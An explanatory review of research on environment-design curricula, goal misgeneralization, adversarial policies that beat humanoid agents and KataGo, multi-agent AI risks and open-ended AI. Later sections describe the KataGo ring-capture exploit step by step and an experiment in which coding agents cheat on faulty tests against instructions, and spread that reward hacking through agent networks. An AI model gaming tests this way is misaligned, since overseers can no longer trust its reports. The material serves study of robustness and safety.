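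If the levels also include ordinary mazes worth 0.9 points each, regret in those mazes can never exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. The agent's policy is still minimax-regret, because no policy can get the largest regret below 1. The guarantee of success in every solvable level does not apply, since no single policy can succeed in both versions of the T-maze.

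Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, running the regret game again on the remaining levels, and repeating. They prove that this keeps the original worst-case guarantee and that the largest regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in tests where ordinary regret-based training stalled. Running ReMiDi until it has covered every level is infeasible, so they present it as a proof of concept.

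A curriculum can also mislead an agent about how common things are. This matters for aleatoric uncertainty, which further experience cannot remove, such as whether there is invisible black ice on the next stretch of road. In one task from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), an agent must choose between an apple, which is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points when correct, and a banana, which is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. The banana is the better choice, averaging 3 points against the apple's 2.1. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 80% of levels, the apple would average 2.4 points and the banana 2, and the agent would wrongly learn to choose the apple.

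Their method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose unusual levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, the simulator redraws the hidden conditions from their real distribution, given what the agent has seen so far, and the agent learns from the resulting outcome. On tracks with ice on 40% of the tiles, SAMPLR agents averaged a return of 195, compared with 95 for domain randomization and 43 for uncorrected robust PLR. At realistic ice rates, they scored 616, compared with 543 for uncorrected robust PLR. The correction requires the designer to know or estimate how often the hidden conditions occur, whereas minimax regret was appealing partly because it needed no such probabilities.

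In competitive games, the difficulty of a level also depends on the opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, including Dennis, 2023) gives an example in which separately choosing the level and the opponent with the highest average regret produces a pairing with a regret of 0.4, even though another pairing has a regret of 0.6. The method keeps past versions of the agent as opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret levels for each. On average over seven laser-tag levels and racing tracks, its agents beat specialists trained only on the level being tested. Its equilibrium guarantee covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

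### Training against the wrong goal

The choice of levels can affect which goal an agent learns as well as how capable it becomes. Suppose a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that learns to seek the corner will still navigate there skillfully when the cheese is somewhere else. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied whether regret-based training prevents it. Dennis is the last of the paper's seven authors.

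They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly at the right one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels in training, and let returns run from 0 to 1. Domain randomization aims to maximize average return, but real training stops short of the optimum, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. The first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level can still be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce that mouse, which might earn nothing in deployment if the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem does not show that training will produce it, because that also depends on which goals networks learn most readily.

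The second theorem concerns a policy $\pi$ whose largest expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable. With $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ for its average return when levels come from a distribution $\Lambda$, it satisfies

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\ge\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

for every $\Lambda$, including whatever the agent meets in deployment. The proof is short. An ideal policy that sees the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so it cannot qualify.

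The proof does not refer to the wrong goal, so it would rule out large failures from any cause. This makes $\varepsilon$ a much stricter standard here than in the first theorem. A policy within 0.01 of the best average return can fail completely in 1% of levels, but a policy within 0.01 of minimax regret cannot fail badly in any. The theorem leaves open whether training can get that close in practice.

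It also assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. If the agent can't see the whole level, the bound weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid, as in the T-maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid games. In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the wrong goal is a dish that usually holds the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key for each chest. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is useful. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

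They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, and ran each regret-based method with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return seen in a level minus the agent's current average return. The "oracle" estimate replaces the highest return seen with the best achievable return, which a graph algorithm can calculate exactly in games this small.

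Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. This worked as the theory predicts, with the adversary in most cases selecting distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution. ACCEL with the oracle estimate generalized correctly in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

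The other regret-based methods failed to prevent misgeneralization once distinguishing levels became rare enough. Robust PLR can't replay a level it has never sampled, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent misgeneralization even when the underlying distribution had no distinguishing levels.

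In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely gets a high return by luck in a level with only three chests, so the highest recorded return was far below what was possible, and the levels that mattered most received low scores. ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse because it generated more levels based on these misleading scores.

The researchers argue that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding rare situations that expose a wrong goal. That seems plausible for the search, but a better adversary doesn't help if the regret estimate is wrong or if the reward function is mistaken in those rare situations.

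### Are regret estimates good enough?

The trouble in Keys and Chests is widespread, because in complex environments nobody knows the best achievable return. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* used two substitutes, which *TRACED* (2025) describes as proxies for regret. Positive value loss averages the occasions when an agent did better than its own value network predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the highest return so far in a level, $R_{\max}$, with the network's prediction $V(s_t)$ at each of $T$ steps:

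$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\right)$$

If an agent has never reached the goal in a solvable maze, both $R_{\max}$ and the prediction may be near zero. The maze then gets a score near zero, even though the true regret is as high as possible.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) proposed a different way to score levels in tasks that end in success or failure. If an agent succeeds in a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. On a navigation benchmark called JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained on high-learnability levels did better on the hardest levels.

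The same experiments included an oracle that used only solvable levels and scored them by the agent's failure rate, which comes close to true regret. It did as well as learnability. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that earlier UED methods had weak results because their approximations were flawed, which is a criticism of the estimates more than of regret itself. But when the researchers included unsolvable levels, the failure-rate score did badly because it gave those levels high scores. The oracle's success therefore depended on knowing which levels were solvable, and a developer usually wouldn't know that.

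Others have since adopted learnability, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses it to choose levels. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it gives a score of zero to feasible levels that the agent cannot yet solve. This is a serious drawback for goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there never gets cheese placed elsewhere, so the mazes that could correct it have zero learnability. The T-maze is also a problem, because guessing succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the maximum learnability score even though there is nothing left to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

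*PACE* (2026) criticises existing scores more generally, as either weakly related to what an agent learns or too noisy and computationally demanding. It also describes PAIRED as tending to choose levels beyond the agent's current ability. Dennis and Jaques had argued instead that regret favours the easiest level the protagonist cannot solve. Their argument depends on a reward for finishing quickly. If success is worth 1 point however long it takes, any maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't has a regret of 1, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing an easier one.

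Training a new agent to its best performance on every candidate level would give a much better estimate, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out that this takes a lot of computation when agents need many interactions to learn. Other researchers are still looking for approximations that need less computation, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

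### From small worlds to large ones

In all of Dennis's UED experiments, a person chose which features could vary. The test mazes and tracks had unfamiliar layouts, but the rules and the reward stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to work if the variable features don't match the setting where the agent will be used. For example, training on every arrangement of walls gives an agent no practice with doors. UED spares the designer from choosing how often each level should appear, but the designer still has to specify what can vary and may leave something out.

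Models that generate environments, such as Genie, could offer a much wider range of levels. The reward would then have to be correct in situations that no person had checked. Experiments on the grid games could not test this, because the games' rewards were simple and correct everywhere. The researchers also knew which wrong goal to look for and built their test levels to reveal it. A developer training a more general system would not have such a test, even if regret-based training had worked.

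## Adversarial opponents, multi-agent risks and open-ended AI

In the goal misgeneralization experiments, the researchers already knew which failure to look for. Another approach is to train an opponent to find failures that nobody has thought of. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained an adversarial policy against one fixed agent, the victim, with a reward that depended only on whether the adversary won.

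The victims came from an earlier project, where they had trained by self-play, practising against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million. The adversary could only move its own body and see how the victim responded. It had no access to the victim's network and couldn't tamper with what the victim observed. Because the victim never changed, the attackers could treat it as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning.

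In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without any contact. To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner, replacing what it saw of the blocker with a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
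| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking makes the runner worse against a normal blocker but protects it almost completely from the adversarial one. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner sees. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins.

The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim 88% of the time, but did worse than normal opponents against the other two. It also did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the four-legged body has fewer joints and so gives the adversary less control over what the victim sees, though four legs are also steadier than two.

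Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in the running game from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner up.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The humanoids were not especially capable, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Dennis, one of eleven authors, constructed a board position that exposed a weakness in KataGo and inspired the project. He also contributed ideas about the method.

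The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their adversary used this access to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, using about 14% as much computation as it took to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

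With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97% of games. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on high-end home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. If the opponent counts as part of the level, the amateurs' wins show that the level can be won, so KataGo's regret is close to the maximum. The attack searches for opponents that produce high regret, much as PAIRED searches for mazes that do.

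The adversary also won 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. These rates are low but surprising for a player that loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned the same strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players used the strategy to beat several more programs. An attacker who can't copy the target program could therefore develop an exploit on one they can copy.

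KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 search steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which Dennis did not co-author, then tested three defences against new adversaries. The table gives results with 65,536 search steps per move.

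| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Longer practice on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences made KataGo harder to beat. Before them, it lost 82% of 50 games even with a million search steps. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Even so, most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to counter.

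Changing the network type didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strengths and habits may never explore the positions it misjudges. In theory, idealised self-play reaches an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, much as PAIRED should reach minimax regret. KataGo's training fell far short of that equilibrium, even though it produced superhuman play.

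A successful attack proves that the agent can fail at least that badly, but it doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. An unsuccessful attack is only weak evidence of safety.

### Failures in groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how groups of agents might fail even when nobody is attacking them. Dennis, one of its 44 authors, gave guidance on the introduction and on the sections about miscoordination, conflict and selection pressures. The report states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

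They identify three ways for a group to fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. In one demonstration, the researchers trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Together the two blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any, as when they exhaust a shared resource.
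- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information mislead others or fail to reach a deal |
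| Network effects | Errors spread between connected agents, or many agents share one flaw |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours traits such as deception |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops, as in the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or bind themselves to harmful threats |
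| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine several agents, or use one compromised agent to infect others |

The examples show that many of these mechanisms are possible, but they give little evidence of how common or severe the failures will be. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risks had not yet appeared, and called for experiments.

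They warn that errors acceptable in a single agent could compound in a network. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a version of this with coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

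Adding a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised this to about 44%. When agents could also see one teammate's accepted cheat, 96% cheated. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, only the planted agent cheated.

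This supports the warning, since testing one agent alone can badly underestimate how often a group will cheat. The related claim, that small changes in how agents are connected can transform a group's behaviour, has less support. Cheating reached 34% in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. The choice of model also mattered. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

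Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether well-aligned agents can also fail as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by studying teams whose members had each received alignment training. They focused on diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for the others, and concluded that giving a single agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

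*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives some reason to doubt Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination would fade as AI systems became more capable. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two services, and groups running five different models left capacity unused. Giving each agent in a group a different random number, rather than the same one, reduced the waste. Similar agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, which is a problem when they need to spread out.

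### What counts as open-ended

All these failures surprised the people who built the systems. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper about systems designed to surprise people. Edward Hughes and Dennis contributed equally to it, and all eight authors were at Google DeepMind.

Their definition involves a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or policies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions. The first, novelty, is that for every $t$ and every $T>t$, some later artifact $T'$ is harder to predict.

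$$\mathbb E[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

The second is learnability: whenever $t<t'<T$, having seen more artifacts makes artifact $T$ easier to predict.

$$\mathbb E[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb E[\ell(t,T)]$$

For example, an endless course would be both novel and learnable if a student who had taken $t$ lessons made $T-t$ mistakes on the exercises for a later lesson $T$. After 10 lessons, the student makes 5 mistakes on lesson 15 and 10 on lesson 20, so later lessons are harder to predict. After 18 lessons, the student makes only 2 mistakes on lesson 20, so the eight extra lessons helped. Television static fails the novelty condition, because an observer soon learns its statistics and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help predict the next one.

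Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it and an alien expert might find nothing new.

As written, the definition's novelty condition is loose. Errors that rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, and so on towards 2, satisfy it forever, even though the increases soon become negligible. The learnability condition is strict, because a single lesson that didn't help with a later one would disqualify the whole course. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023) oppose quantifying open-endedness.

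### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks must be able to keep making discoveries, because people do. They argue that training on a fixed dataset won't be enough, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They accept that some dataset might teach a model to keep inventing, but they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, because people seldom record how discoveries happen and an inventor has to respond to each new result. They propose combining foundation models, which have learned roughly what people find interesting, with algorithms that set new tasks and learn from the outcomes.

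However, a system could be superhuman without being open-ended. A program that never changes could outperform people on a long list of tasks without producing an endless series of surprises. The argument works only if endless discovery is one of the tasks, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A system might also make discoveries that no person could learn from, in which case it would be superhuman but, by this definition, not open-ended for human observers. Neither objection affects the more modest claim that open-ended learning is a promising way to build superhuman systems.

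Open-endedness doesn't guarantee that a system will learn everything important. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within the narrow domain of Go because experts found its successive policies surprising and could learn from them. KataGo, a later Go program trained in a similar way, still lost to a trap that amateurs can learn to avoid.

Existing systems eventually run out of new things to learn, too. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained on a curriculum drawn from 25 billion possible tasks, but the novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month, limited by the size of its network and the richness of its tasks.

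### Learning playable worlds from video

Video could supply much richer environments. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a model with 11 billion parameters on internet videos. Given a text description, a photograph or a sketch, Genie generates a world that a user can control frame by frame. The videos had no labels showing which actions produced which changes, so the model had to infer the actions. It does this with three components, whose training *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes:

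1. An encoder learns to compress video frames into compact codes, and a decoder learns to turn the codes back into images.
2. An action model learns to summarise the change from one frame to the next as a "latent action".
3. A dynamics model learns to predict the next code, $z_{t+1}=F(z_t,a_t)$, from the current code $z_t$ and the latent action $a_t$.

Suppose a video shows a game character standing at the edge of a platform. The character might jump or turn back, and the earlier frames don't determine which. The dynamics model can predict the next frame better if the latent action encodes which one happens. The latent action has to be small, because otherwise it could describe the whole next frame. If it has only a few possible values, one may come to mean "jump" across many videos. A user can then choose that value, and the dynamics model generates what happens next.

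Genie learns what tends to follow on screen, without explicit rules of physics, so an agent trained in its worlds could learn to rely on Genie's mistakes. The worlds also come without goals. Hughes and colleagues suggest pairing such models with learned reward models that judge an agent's behaviour from images and text. Researchers presented one candidate reward model in 2023 at the second Agent Learning in Open-Endedness (ALOE) workshop.

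### Keeping open-ended systems under control

According to his MATS profile, Dennis currently aims to find approaches to safe and controllable open-ended systems that are compatible with the large-scale ones driving AI discovery. This extends his concern with problem specification, because the designer of an open-ended system may not know in advance what tasks it will take on.

Hughes and colleagues discuss several dangers of open-ended AI. People could misuse a system's discoveries, or the system could pursue the wrong goal while exploring. It would also be hard to steer, because it is unpredictable by design and often has no fixed objective that a person could adjust. Left alone in a field as broad as mathematics, it might spend its time on obscure theorems, so it would need to bring unexpected and important results to people's attention. Systems that are safe on their own could also interact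 badly.

The authors argue that safety and usefulness largely go together. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't oversee the system or learn from it, so it is no longer open-ended for them. The authors suggest possible remedies, including automated tools for interpreting AI systems and designs that teach the observer, but don't test any.

However, being able to learn from a system is weak protection. A chemist could learn steadily from a series of increasingly deadly poisons. The observer also decides which features to predict, so someone who tracks only a program's speed could miss a security flaw in it.

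Hughes and colleagues expect some dangers to be impossible to foresee, and they want people and AI systems to adapt together as problems emerge. This approach works only if people can recover from the early failures.
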